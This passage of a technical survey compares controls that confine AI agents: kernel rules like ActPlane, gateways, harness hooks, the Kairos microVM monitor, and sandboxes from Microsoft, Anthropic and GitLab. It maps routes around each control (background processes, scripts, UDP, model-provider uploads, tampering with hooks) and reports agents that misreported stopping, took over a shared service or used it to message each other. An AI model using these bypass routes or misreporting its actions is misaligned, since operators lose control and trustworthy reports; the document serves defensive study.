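ActPlane labels whole processes and files, which is coarser than CaMeL's labeling of individual values. A program that reads one secret and 1,000 harmless records carries the secret's label afterwards, whatever it sends. This could be a serious problem for an agent, because its harness receives the output of every tool. If the harness gets a label that forbids outside connections, it may no longer be able to contact the model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that labels can accumulate until objects become too restricted, and they suggest starting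 a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels. The rule that set a label can also allow its removal, but an agent can't remove safety labels that come from a higher authority.

### How rules reach the kernel and the agent

An agent that writes its own rules could try to add an exception for itself. ActPlane therefore distinguishes the rules a user or operator loads before the agent starts from those the agent adds later. A privileged process installs the earlier rules, and the agent can't change them.

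Each group of processes belongs to a policy domain. A sub-agent inherits every rule of the agent that started it, and either agent can add rules for itself and its descendants. A checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an inherited rule. For example, it refuses a new label that would satisfy an "unless" clause in the operator's policy. If an attacker controls the agent completely, the agent may add no useful rules, but the operator's rules still apply. Progent's solver serves a similar purpose for tool calls.

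A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, and an eBPF program in the kernel looks up each event in those tables. The program uses LSM hooks to block operations and tracepoints to record events and kill processes.

When a rule matches, the kernel reports only the rule's number. A program outside the kernel looks up the rule's text after `because` and writes it to a file, and a hook in the harness passes it to the model. An ordinary kernel refusal, by contrast, usually gives a program a standard "operation not permitted" error, from which an agent can't tell whether it should run the tests, use another directory or give up.

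### ActPlane's tests

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the 607 policies and had an agent write five short sequences of coding work for each. Two sequences obeyed the policy and three broke it, directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. Another agent then continued each sequence for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome.

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three controls on tool calls (a language model acting as a filter, pattern matching and FIDES) detected 34–40%. That range, which has circulated as the share of violations that tool-call checks catch, depends on how Zheng and colleagues built the test. They designed two of their three kinds of violation to avoid the tool call, so the same percentages can't be assumed for agents doing ordinary work. The judge counted a warning as a success if the agent received it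 and it identified the violation, so a detected violation was not necessarily prevented.

The most useful result is that the agent moved towards compliance after 97.7% of the detected violations when ActPlane gave its reasons, compared with 31.4% when it gave only a generic refusal. The kernel detected nearly as many violations with the generic refusal. With explanations, however, ActPlane wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 sequences that had obeyed the policy, compared with 1 without explanations. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18. After one round of corrections to the rules, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 violations it had originally failed on, but Zheng and colleagues reran the same cases, so this doesn't show how well the corrected rules would handle new ones.

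The second test is closer to the work of an agent with access to company systems. OpenAgentSafety contains 361 tasks that involve an unsafe act, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. A model wrote a policy from each task's description before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe act in 78 of them (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

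The 74% is probably higher than an operator would get against prompt injection, because these task descriptions often named the file or command involved in the unsafe act. An injected instruction might arrive halfway through a task whose description mentioned neither. The 28 remaining failures included harmful messages and files, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. Others were changes inside another service, such as a database, that never passed through ActPlane's hooks.

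Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 21 coding tasks, which they chose from a benchmark of 217 because each had at least one requirement that the kernel could check. ActPlane raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 percentage points.

### An overhead of 1.9% to 8.4%

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time to replay 68 of an agent's tool actions. It added 6.5% to the time to compile the Linux kernel, and up to 8.4% with 100 rules. Compiling is the harder case because it opens files and starts processes almost continuously, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

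Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 with 100 rules. The relative increase is large, but it would be hard to notice in most agents' work because a model call takes seconds. For an agent that mostly builds large programs, the overhead would probably be closer to the higher figures. All the measurements come from one machine, and no rule fired during them, so they exclude the overhead of reporting a violation and the time the agent takes to respond to it.

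### ClawLess and OpenShell

ActPlane lets a fallible agent help write its policy. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the agent will eventually become malicious and be capable of sophisticated attacks, so it leaves the policy to developers. A developer states in formal logic what each part of the system may read, write or execute. A solver checks that these permissions meet general requirements, for example that a downloaded script never has more access than the agent that runs it.

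ClawLess then translates the policy into rules for individual system calls. For example, copying a file to a network connection requires permission to read the file and to write to the connection. Rules can also change over time, so an agent may be allowed to use the network but blocked from sending anything after it reads a sensitive file.

ClawLess enforces its rules with gVisor and with eBPF programs that run when a system call begins. If the call is to open a file, the file's name is still in the calling program's own memory at that point. ActPlane is better suited to refusing such a call because its LSM hooks run after the kernel has found the file. ClawLess reports no tests of security or speed, and its argument assumes that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities. The solver can show that a policy is consistent with its requirements, but not that the software enforcing it is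 correct.

OpenShell is closer to a product, and Red Hat includes it in OpenShift AI 3.5 as a developer preview. It uses Landlock to limit the files an agent can use, seccomp to block dangerous system calls, and a network namespace to give the agent its own restricted view of the network. Open Policy Agent, the engine that Arcjet also uses, adds rules about destinations, web addresses and request methods. For example, an operator can let `curl` read from GitHub without letting it make changes there or giving another program the same access.

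An OpenShell sandbox starts with no outbound access. When OpenShell refuses a connection, it reports the missing rule to the agent, which can propose adding it. A developer outside the sandbox can approve or reject the proposal, or OpenShell can approve it automatically after a formal check that the new rule doesn't, for instance, let a program use credentials at a new destination. Automatic approval makes OpenShell more permissive than Progent, which requires approval for every expansion. It suits unattended servers better, but the operator has to trust that the check covers every dangerous kind of expansion.

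Red Hat's claim that a manipulated agent can't bypass controls in the kernel is too strong, because the kernel has flaws of its own, including the one in KVM that a researcher found in Vercel's contest. Red Hat also gives no test results for OpenShell. The guarantees from Zheng and colleagues don't cover an attacker who takes over the kernel.

### Missing context and a shared policy

The main objection to kernel mediation is that the kernel gets precise information about operations but very little about their purpose. Suppose two employees ask the same agent to open a customer's file, and only one of them is allowed to. If one process handles both requests, the kernel receives the same system call from the same process. Similarly, when the agent sends an encrypted request over a network connection, the kernel has the destination address but not the contents of the request, which might read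 a record or delete a server.

*Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents*, from Tigera, which sells security software for Kubernetes, proposes putting a gateway between agents and their tools and having the kernel control what happens inside the agent's environment. The gateway checks the agent's identity, the tool requested and how many other agents have passed the task along. It can let low-risk finance agents use read-only finance tools but refuse a request that has passed through too many agents. The kernel can restrict an analyst agent to its own workspace and let it connect only to the gateway and approved model services.

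Tigera writes both sets of rules in one policy language, Cedar. Its software translates the rules about files, processes and connections into eBPF, while rules about identity and delegation stay at the gateway. Using one language is a sensible way to keep two teams from writing contradictory policies, and having both sets of rules in one place makes changes easier to review. But the kernel still lacks the information needed to detect when the gateway has allowed a request for the wrong reason. Tigera is describing its own product and reports no measurements.

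Separate processes would answer part of the objection more directly. If the harness starts a new group of processes for each task and loads that task's rules first, the kernel can apply different limits to different users without identifying them. ActPlane's policy domains support this arrangement. It fails when one long-running process serves all users, and it still can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea.

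### What kernel rules could have done in the Azure cases

The screenshot upload is the easiest of Microsoft's four failures to stop. A kernel rule that let the agent's processes connect only to approved addresses would have blocked it, and the agent could not have bypassed the rule by writing a script. An egress proxy would still be easier to maintain, because the kernel's connection hook receives IP addresses rather than domain names.

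In the GitHub login case, Landlock or an LSM hook could have kept the agent's tools from reading the harness's source code, even though the tools and the code were on the same machine. A model could still have written its own login code, as it could have if the harness had been moved out of the agent's environment. A kernel rule also can't easily distinguish a file of login tokens from any other file the agent saves.

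The customer's secret would still have reached the agent's memory, because a kernel hook doesn't inspect the text an agent reads. An operator could have kept the file's contents out of the memory store by labelling the file in advance, but only if they had known the secret was there.

A kernel rule could have prevented the virtual machine shutdown under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose the agent shuts down machines with Azure's command-line tool, `az`, and a separate program runs all five safety checks and reports success only if every check passes. An ActPlane rule could refuse the shutdown command until that program has succeeded, even if the agent puts the command in a script. But in ActPlane, such a condition stays satisfied once met, so passing the checks on one machine would also permit the shutdown of the next. To avoid this, the operator would need a new group of processes for each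 machine. And if a script contacted Azure without using `az`, the rule could not identify the shutdown, because at the kernel level it would appear only as an encrypted connection to a service the agent is supposed to use.

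## Which actions each control can see

A control can refuse an action only if the action passes through it. Developers tend to find the routes around a control one at a time, sometimes after an agent has used them. Toyoda and colleagues tried to list all these routes in advance, then measured which actions real controls check.

### Fifteen paths from a decision to its effect

An action path is a route from a model's decision to its effect. Toyoda and colleagues listed the paths they found in existing harnesses, and two AI models each made their own list. After criticising one another's lists, the researchers and models settled on 15 paths in nine families.

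| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | A tool that only computes something in memory; a tool whose own code opens files or connections |
| Programs the harness starts | A command that finishes before the tool call returns; a background process that continues afterwards |
| Network traffic other than tool calls | A direct connection, such as one made with `curl`; a message to a local helper program, which may pass it on |
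| Remote tool servers | A tool call over HTTP |
| Local tool servers | A tool call through a child process's input and output (stdio); a tool call through another local channel |
| Nested calls | A tool that itself calls a tool server |
| Delegation | A task given to a sub-agent |
| Deferred execution | A job handed to a scheduler or another long-running service |
| Routes without a tool call | A change the harness makes after reading the model's ordinary text; a protocol request other than a tool call, such as reading an MCP resource; a request from a tool server back to the harness |

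Some of these paths differ only in timing. If a command finishes before its tool call returns, the check on that call covers the command. But a background process can open a file an hour later, when there is no new tool call for the harness to check. A scheduled job is even harder to trace, because the program that runs it doesn't descend from the harness.

### Eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out the outcome for each path under eight placements of a control. A control checks a path if the action has to pass an enforcement point. A separate mechanism, such as a network filter, may prevent the action without consulting the policy. If neither happens, the action bypasses the control. For some combinations of path and placement, the outcome depends on how the operator connects the parts.

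| Placement | Checks | Prevents | Depends on setup | Bypassed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| That gateway, plus a filter blocking direct outgoing traffic | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for HTTP and local tool servers, plus the filter | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The permission system and the HTTP gateway together | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
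| A policy engine at the harness's dispatch hook | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway checks only tool calls over HTTP. If local tool servers also sit behind it, it checks their two paths as well. The harness's permission system checks all three kinds of tool call, plus commands and tools that work only in memory. Adding an HTTP gateway therefore gives the operator a second check on some of the requests the harness already checks.

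A control in the kernel misses only the tools that work in memory, which have no effect outside the harness process. It sees a scheduled job only if its hooks cover the process that later runs the job.

Five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel: operations that a tool's own code performs, messages to local helpers, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining gateways with harness checks doesn't help, because neither has an enforcement point on those paths.

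The count of five paths that bypass every placement above the kernel depends on a debatable classification. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of operations that bypass the harness's checks. But Claude Code applies permission rules to tool calls, so it can refuse an edit before the tool's code runs. The file operations inside the tool get no further check, but neither do the operations inside a command, and the study counts commands as checked. Counting the file tools as checked too would reduce the five paths to four. The other consistent option, counting commands as unchecked, would make the harness's permission system look much weaker on commands.

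The table also marks nested calls and non-tool protocol requests as bypassing the combined permission system and gateway. For the gateway alone, whether they bypass it depends on the setup. Adding a permission system shouldn't remove a check that the gateway already makes, so the combined row probably understates the coverage.

### Replaying the same 15 actions

To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each placement. Seven were tool calls, over HTTP or stdio. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or used the network directly. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths.

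A program replayed the actions through a real harness without a language model, so every run contained the same behaviour. Before each run, the program issued an action that the policy had to deny, and it continued only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that the actions were bypassing.

The study checked the controls' own logs against a record of what happened in the host's kernel, made by Tracee, an independent sensor based on eBPF. It counted a denial only if Tracee's record showed no sign that the action had taken place.

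The Pi harness ran under all eight placements. The plain gateway test gave the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw. The gateway was the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, Pi supplied the checks inside the harness, and ActPlane was the kernel control.

| Placement | The 7 tool calls | The 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Checked the HTTP calls | All bypassed it |
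| That gateway, plus the filter | Checked the HTTP calls | The filter prevented 2; the rest bypassed both |
| Gateway for HTTP and local tool servers, plus the filter | Checked all 7 | The filter prevented 2; the rest bypassed both |
| Harness checks, with or without the HTTP gateway | Checked all 7 | All bypassed them |
| ActPlane | All bypassed it | Checked 7; 1 bypassed it |

An operator who installed both a gateway and harness checks would therefore have had two records of some tool calls but no policy decision on the other eight actions. ActPlane allowed six of those eight actions and denied one by killing a process as it started, but it checked none of the tool calls.

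No run used ActPlane and harness checks together, but the actions were the same each time, so the separate results can be combined. Together, the two controls checked 14 of the 15 actions. The exception was a message over UDP, a protocol for sending data without setting up a connection. In its own runs, the network filter had prevented both direct network actions. These results support Toyoda and colleagues' recommendation to combine harness checks with kernel monitoring, at least for these actions.

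### Seven actions instead of nearly all

According to the table's predictions, a kernel control will check 13 paths, including both kinds of tool call in the experiment, but ActPlane checked seven of 15 actions and no tool calls. The predictions are based on what a control could check from the kernel, which nearly every action uses at some point. A product checks only the operations its developers have installed hooks for.

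Zheng and colleagues list hooks for starting, copying and ending processes, for opening, reading, writing and deleting files, and for making connections. They promise to check every event that reaches a configured hook. The hooks missed the UDP message, probably because a program can send one without first making a connection. ActPlane's developers had documented this gap.

Toyoda and colleagues attribute the missed tool calls to ActPlane's hooks too, but don't explain each miss. A likely reason is that a harness can open a connection or pipe to a tool server once and then send many calls through it, so a check on opening the connection would run only once. A hook on each message would run for every call, but the message might be encrypted, and even in plain text the kernel would have to parse it to find the tool's name.

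The paper says its runs confirmed the predicted outcomes for all eight placements. This is hard to accept for the kernel, since the table marks the two kinds of tool call as checked, but all seven calls in the experiment bypassed ActPlane. It would be more accurate to say that the runs supported the predictions for gateways and harnesses, and showed that ActPlane falls well short of what a control in the kernel can do.

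ActPlane was also the only kernel control they tested. They ran it on one version of Linux because it failed to load on the two others they tried. It used tracepoints, which let it kill a process but not block an operation before it happened. Another product, or ActPlane with more hooks, could produce quite different numbers.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about the 11 paths it didn't exercise, which include background processes, scheduled jobs and sub-agents. Its process launches didn't test the path for ordinary commands either. Checking an action also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since a gateway that allows every request still checks each one. The study measured where policies apply and didn't test whether they stop attacks.

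### The same action through another tool

The researchers chose the actions in the replay, so it can't show how often agents take an unchecked path on their own. Reports show that the problem also occurs in working products. For example, Microsoft closed a gap in Azure SRE Agent that had left an action blocked in one tool available through another channel. Microsoft doesn't identify the channel or report whether the agent used it in production. Within a single incident, the agent may replan between any two calls and reach the same effect through three different tools. For every control, Microsoft's reviewers now ask whether another tool or path leads to the same effect.

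*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in three deployed command-line agents, where one tool enforced a boundary that another didn't. In the experiments, one agent also reported that it had stopped while its process kept running. This is the problem with background processes in Toyoda and colleagues' list, since ending the agent's turn doesn't necessarily end the processes it started.

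Combining two controls can also let an action bypass one of them. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines a system with a guard in the harness and a Docker container that has no network access. When the guard approves a tool call that needs the network, the harness makes the request from outside the container. The container still blocks scripts inside it from connecting directly. But only the guard checks the requests that the harness makes, so the container can't stop one that the guard wrongly approved.

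### A monitor around the whole virtual machine

Toyoda and colleagues' eight placements include a network filter, but not a monitor that handles everything leaving a virtual machine. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe one. Their system, Kairos, runs an unmodified agent in a microVM, including its harness, tools and any programs it writes. The microVM has three channels to the outside:

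- The file channel leads to the user's working directory, which stays on the host. A program on the host carries out every operation on those files.
- The network channel leads to an egress proxy that terminates TLS. A firewall rule sends all outgoing traffic there.
- The control channel is a terminal connection that brings in the user's task and returns the agent's answer.

The monitor runs on the host and receives each operation on a channel as an event. An event records the channel, direction, operation, path or destination, and content. If a tool call, a shell command and a script each write the same text to the same file, they produce the same event.

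Kairos guarantees that every effect outside the environment passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent doesn't cooperate, but they assume that effects can leave the environment only through the three channels and that the agent can't escape the microVM. A flaw like the one a researcher found in KVM during Vercel's contest would make the second assumption false.

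In theory, this arrangement covers most of the routes that escape gateways and harness checks. If a background process in the microVM opens a connection an hour later, the connection still goes through the proxy, as do those from local helpers and schedulers in the microVM. A tool that works only in memory doesn't cross the boundary, but it changes nothing outside. Effects that occur later on another machine can still escape the monitor. For example, if the agent asks a cloud service to run a job overnight, the monitor receives the request but not the operations the job performs.

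Toyoda and colleagues' conclusion about the five uncovered paths therefore applies to gateways and harness checks, but not to every control outside the agent's kernel. Kairos gets its coverage without hooks in that kernel, by removing the other exits. A single egress proxy does the same for network traffic, and Kairos extends the method to files.

### Holding a change until its purpose is clearer

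Checking every action is of limited use if the monitor has to decide too early. Suppose an agent sets up a code repository by following a stranger's guide, which tells it to install a script that `git` runs before each commit. Many projects use such scripts for good reasons, so refusing the script would break those projects, but allowing it could let an attacker's program into the repository.

Kairos can hold the change while the agent continues. It writes the script to a temporary layer that appears inside the microVM as part of the directory, and leaves the real directory unchanged. When the agent commits, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside server. The policy blocks the request, and Kairos now has enough evidence to discard the script.

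The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision to a reviewer, which can be a person or a language model. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids, and the reviewer can't overrule a refusal. For any other effect, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a recipient, a destination or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. It releases the effect if both checks pass and defers the decision if either fails.

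File changes are the easiest to hold because the agent can work on the temporary copy. When a request would change something on another service, the agent can continue with a stand-in reply, and the proxy sends the real request only after approval. A request that fetches information has to wait for a decision before it is sent, because the agent needs the real reply. The Kairos prototype can hold only one group of changes at a time, so a new uncertain change forces a decision on the earlier ones. If the reviewer rejects a change, Kairos notifies the agent, but the agent's memory may still contain the stand-in reply.

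Kairos decides whether a value came from a trusted source by comparing it with values it has recorded from those sources, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. Anything that doesn't match goes to the reviewer. This method can't follow a value that the agent deliberately encodes, so the authorisation tests assume the agent doesn't encode values this way. The guarantee that effects pass through the monitor doesn't depend on this assumption.

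### Results from simulated tools

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks and on AutoDojo's adaptive attacks, with GPT-4.1 reviewing the deferred effects. The AgentDyn and AutoDojo results without Kairos come from those benchmarks' publications.

| Test | Attack success without Kairos | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed without Kairos | With Kairos |
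|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 agent | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o agent | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini agent | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

In the same test setup on AgentDojo, Progent allowed 11.5% of attacks and completed 78.2% of ordinary tasks, while CaMeL allowed 0.2% and completed 38.0%. Kairos has the better balance between blocking attacks and completing tasks in this test, though each configuration ran only once.

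On AgentDojo, the policy released 83% of effects without a reviewer when there was no attack. When Hempel and colleagues refused every uncertain effect instead of deferring it to a reviewer, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often.

Holding changes caused more trouble in AgentDyn, where the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Later steps often depended on changes that Kairos was still holding. An agent repairing a cloud system would probably have the same problem often, because it can't tell whether a restart has fixed a fault until the restart has happened.

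The benchmarks simulate tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine for an action to leave, and the tests didn't exercise the boundary itself. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned every simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The adapter gave the policy the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified in advance which argument contained the destination and whether the action was reversible.

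At the real boundary, the monitor would receive file operations and network requests instead of the labeled actions the adapter supplied. It might have to infer from a web request that the agent was issuing a refund. The attack figures therefore show how well the monitor decides when every action is clearly labeled. Unlike Toyoda and colleagues' experiment, they don't measure coverage, and real deployments may defer more actions or decide them less accurately.

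The boundary exists as working software, with real file and network channels. The file channel took about 1.9 milliseconds per operation when measured, and the proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds per request. But nobody has yet replayed a set of known actions against the boundary and compared its log with an independent sensor's log, which would be the natural way to test the claim that every effect passes the monitor.

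### Places the monitor doesn't reach

The prototype's file channel covers only the working directory. It does not cover the microVM's main disk, which holds the agent's tools and credentials, so the monitor has no record of the agent reading a key there. The monitor would still receive any request that carried the key out, but might not recognise the key as sensitive.

Traffic to the agent's model provider is a more serious exception. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider doesn't collude with an attacker. The attack on Claude Cowork, which sent a user's files to Anthropic's API with an attacker's key, needed no collusion. As described, Kairos would log the same kind of upload and let it through. Accepting only the operator's own account key would help, as it did for Anthropic.

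The monitor also can't see what a service does after receiving a request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the OpenAI incident as a failure of complete mediation, because the shared package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Agents in separate sandboxes also exchanged messages through data they wrote to the same service. A monitor at each sandbox's boundary would have received the requests to the package service. If the operator's policy allowed requests to that service, the monitor could have let them all through without detecting where the service connected next.

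Where the agent's harness runs also affects which actions a control at the microVM's boundary can see. Kairos puts the whole agent inside the microVM, whereas Microsoft keeps Azure SRE Agent's harness in a separate trusted runtime. Actions that this harness performs itself don't cross the microVM's boundary, so an operator using Microsoft's layout would also need to monitor the runtime's connections to get Kairos's coverage.

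Wider coverage would have only partly helped with the unwanted virtual machine shutdown. If every exit had been monitored, the request that Microsoft's approval policy missed would have been checked, whether it came from a tool, a command or a script. But if the machine's name had come from a trusted alert and Azure was an approved destination, Kairos's policy could have allowed the shutdown without a reviewer being asked about the two missing safety checks.

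## Whether the agent can reach and alter the control

A control that checks every action can still fail if the agent can switch it off. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof for this reason, and Microsoft gives a similar reason for moving its controls off the machine where Azure SRE Agent runs its own code.

### Microsoft's argument against shared machines

Microsoft says that better checks inside the harness would not have fixed its original design. A hook could inspect the agent's commands, but the agent could also inspect the hook, change it, stop it or go around it. The argument has four steps:

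1. The agent can write programs and run them on the machine.
2. The hook's code, rules and running process are on the same machine, and the agent's programs have enough rights to reach them.
3. Those programs could therefore read the rules, edit them, end the process or use a route the hook doesn't cover.
4. Sooner or later an agent does whatever its environment permits, because of an attack or by mistake, so operators can't rely on the hook.

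The argument depends on the second half of step 2. An operating system can run the agent and the control under different accounts and keep the agent away from the control's files and processes, so sharing a machine doesn't by itself let the agent alter the control. Azure SRE Agent had no such barrier, and coding assistants on laptops often don't either.

Microsoft's evidence covers only part of step 3. In the GitHub login case, the agent read the harness's code, and Microsoft later found an action that was still available through a channel its hooks didn't cover. Microsoft reports no case of the agent editing or stopping a hook, so that part of the step is a prediction from the design. Moving the harness to a separate machine doesn't close a route that its hooks miss.

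### Two meanings of "inside execution"

Microsoft's redesign is also the best counterexample to its own argument. It puts the harness in a trusted runtime outside the agent's microVM. A hook inside the harness process can still check each tool call, but a program in the microVM can't open the hook's files or stop its process.

A check "inside execution" can be in the process that runs the agent loop or in the environment that runs the agent's code. On a laptop both are usually on one machine under one login, so the difference rarely comes up. Microsoft's objection applies to a check in the environment that runs the agent's code, but not to one in a separate harness process. A company that buys a hook for its agents should therefore ask where the agents' shell commands run.

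The two places are the same in many deployments, including those that Anthropic recommends for Claude Code. In these deployments, a program the agent writes might reach a hook, but not the limits that the container or virtual machine imposes from outside. The system in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* separates the two places. It keeps the guard and harness outside a container and uses read-only mounts to protect files inside it.

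The objection also has little force when the agent can't run code. The customer-support agent from the refund example has a few fixed tools and no shell, so it can't edit the hook unless a flaw in one of those tools lets it run code.

### Reaching a control from another machine

A control on another machine still has to receive the agent's requests, and a flaw in how it handles them can let the agent in. The package service in the OpenAI incident ran outside the agents' sandboxes, but the agents took control of it by sending it requests. Microsoft limits this risk by keeping the interface between the microVM and the trusted runtime narrow, but doesn't report any tests of that interface.

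An agent may also get an exception without altering the control. When Claude Code runs on a user's machine, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork had no outside process that could grant exceptions. That design is better for an unattended server, where nobody can judge whether an exception is justified.

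Attackers can also use settings files to subvert the control. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In one, Claude Code loaded a repository's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could define a hook in those settings and so run code through a mechanism that operators rely on for control. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has accepted. If no user is present to accept them, the operator would need to load hooks only from a location that neither the repository nor the agent can write to.

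When policy is bound to a workload's identity, the remote service makes the decisive check, and the agent's programs can reach that service only through requests. The issuing of identities is more vulnerable, because SPIRE's helper runs on the agent's host and queries the operating system to identify the calling program. Code that controlled the operating system could probably get the helper to issue one program's identity to another, and the remote service would accept it because the identity itself is genuine.

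### Protecting a control on the same machine

An operator who can't separate the harness from the agent's code can still restrict what that code can access. GitLab runs its Duo agents' jobs in Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the agent can write to its working directory and the shared temporary directory, but not to the directory that holds the sandbox's settings. GitLab's code change *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* removed an older setting that had mixed the platform's configuration with the agent's scratch space.

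File permissions don't help if someone else can loosen the policy. GitLab lets administrators choose whether a project may allow additional network destinations through its own configuration file. In the stricter mode, the project can only block more destinations. That mode is safer for an agent that edits repositories, because its changes to that file could take effect without review.

Another approach is to detect tampering. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, treat an agent that rewrites its own policy files or unloads its guards as a separate kind of threat. Their harness, ActiveSecHarness, records a cryptographic digest (a short fingerprint) of each tool's code when an operator registers the tool. It recomputes the digest before every call and refuses the call if the digest has changed. It also keeps digests of its guard modules so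 that a later check can detect changes. It encrypts part of its audit log, with the keys held outside the agent's workspace, because a readable log would show an attacker file paths and guard rules.

In Hegelich and colleagues' own evaluation, the harness blocked 23 of the 24 attacks in the group that includes self-tampering, before they added rules for the attacks it had missed. But the benchmark gave the harness descriptions of tool calls and didn't run destructive programs, so it tested whether the harness refuses a request to tamper. That is easier than withstanding a program already running with the harness's rights, which might change the stored digest or the code that checks it. Digests are good at catching accidental changes and partial tampering, but they don't replace a barrier between the agent's code and the guard.

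### Whose kernel enforces the rule

An ordinary program can't edit the kernel, so kernel rules are harder to alter than a hook in the agent's process. But part of a kernel control usually runs outside the kernel. BPFence, described in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), uses a background program, or daemon, to load eBPF rules, attach them to kernel hooks and report violations. The daemon can also update the rules while they are in force, so anyone who can command it can change the policy without finding a flaw in the kernel.

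Whether the agent can remove the rules also depends on which kernel holds them. An agent in a container uses the host's kernel, so the operator can load the rules from outside the container. If the container is well configured, an agent with administrator rights inside it can't remove them. But an attacker who exploited a serious flaw in that kernel could defeat both the rules and the container and take control of the host.

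Rules that distinguish `git` from a script in a microVM have to run in the microVM's own kernel (the guest kernel), because the host's kernel doesn't handle the guest's individual file operations. Microsoft gives its agent full control inside the microVM, and a program with full administrator rights there can normally unload eBPF rules or stop the daemon that manages them. Microsoft's objection to hooks therefore also applies to these kernel rules, because they run in the same environment as the code they restrict.

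With a microVM, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. An operator can also keep the guest's rules useful by running the agent as an ordinary user and loading the rules before it starts, although this takes away some of the freedom that Microsoft wanted its agent to have.

### Claude Cowork after a takeover of the guest

The first version of Claude Cowork ran Claude as an ordinary user in a Linux virtual machine. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in its design. Four depend on the guest kernel, so an agent with administrator rights in the guest might defeat them. The other two are enforced outside the guest kernel and would remain in place. Anthropic kept the four inner mechanisms minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation.

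Anthropic's count suggests that a useful way to assess any design is to assume the agent has taken over the guest and work out what still limits it. In Cowork, such an agent could damage the folder the user had selected and anything it could reach through connectors the user had added. The user's other files would still be outside the virtual machine, and the user's credentials would be in the host's password store.

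The proxy that Anthropic added to stop uploads under an attacker's key is more exposed to the agent because it runs inside the virtual machine. It stops the reported attack, since a hidden instruction that only gets Claude to send a request can't get past it. But a program with administrator rights in the virtual machine could probably stop or replace the proxy. The outer filter would still allow traffic to Anthropic's API, so uploads under the attacker's key might then get through.

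### Newly written controls

Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer tends to be the one a company builds itself. Before launching code execution on claude.ai, it focused its security review on the parts it had built around gVisor. Its own allowlist proxy later failed in Claude Cowork, while the established isolation software did not fail.

This is one company's experience, and the proxy is a poor example. It failed because its rule allowed every use of an approved domain, and a mature proxy with the same rule would have let the same files out. The bugs in Docker's credential proxy fit better because the microVM held while newer code left out a check. But KVM had been tested for years when a researcher in Vercel's contest found a way through it.

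Even so, the finding should make operators cautious about the newest controls, such as ActPlane, Kairos and OpenShell, which few attackers have had reason to study. Adding a control can also give attackers a new target. Kairos's monitor runs on the host and interprets the file operations and network requests that leave the microVM, so a flaw in the monitor might open a route to the host that a plain microVM wouldn't have.

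Operators can limit this risk by adding a new control to an established boundary without loosening the boundary. If the new control fails, they still have the original protection. The failure leaves them less protected than they were before adding the control if they relaxed the boundary because they trusted it, for example by opening network destinations that the new control was supposed to supervise.

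### Protection that fails to start

A control can also disappear without anyone attacking it. GitLab's sandbox needs an installed runtime and permission to create separate views of users and files. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the agent's job without the sandbox and prints a warning in the job's log. The network rules then don't apply, so the agent can connect to any address its host can reach. On an unattended server, the agent may have finished before anyone reads the warning.

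GitLab now offers a setting that makes a job fail if the sandbox can't start. Administrators can apply it to a whole installation, and individual projects can't turn it off. GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own system image or setup script, because it checks for the sandbox program inside the job, where those projects control what the check finds.

For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting traffic with a firewall on the host or a network policy in Kubernetes. Those restrictions would also help with custom images, because they don't depend on any program in the job.

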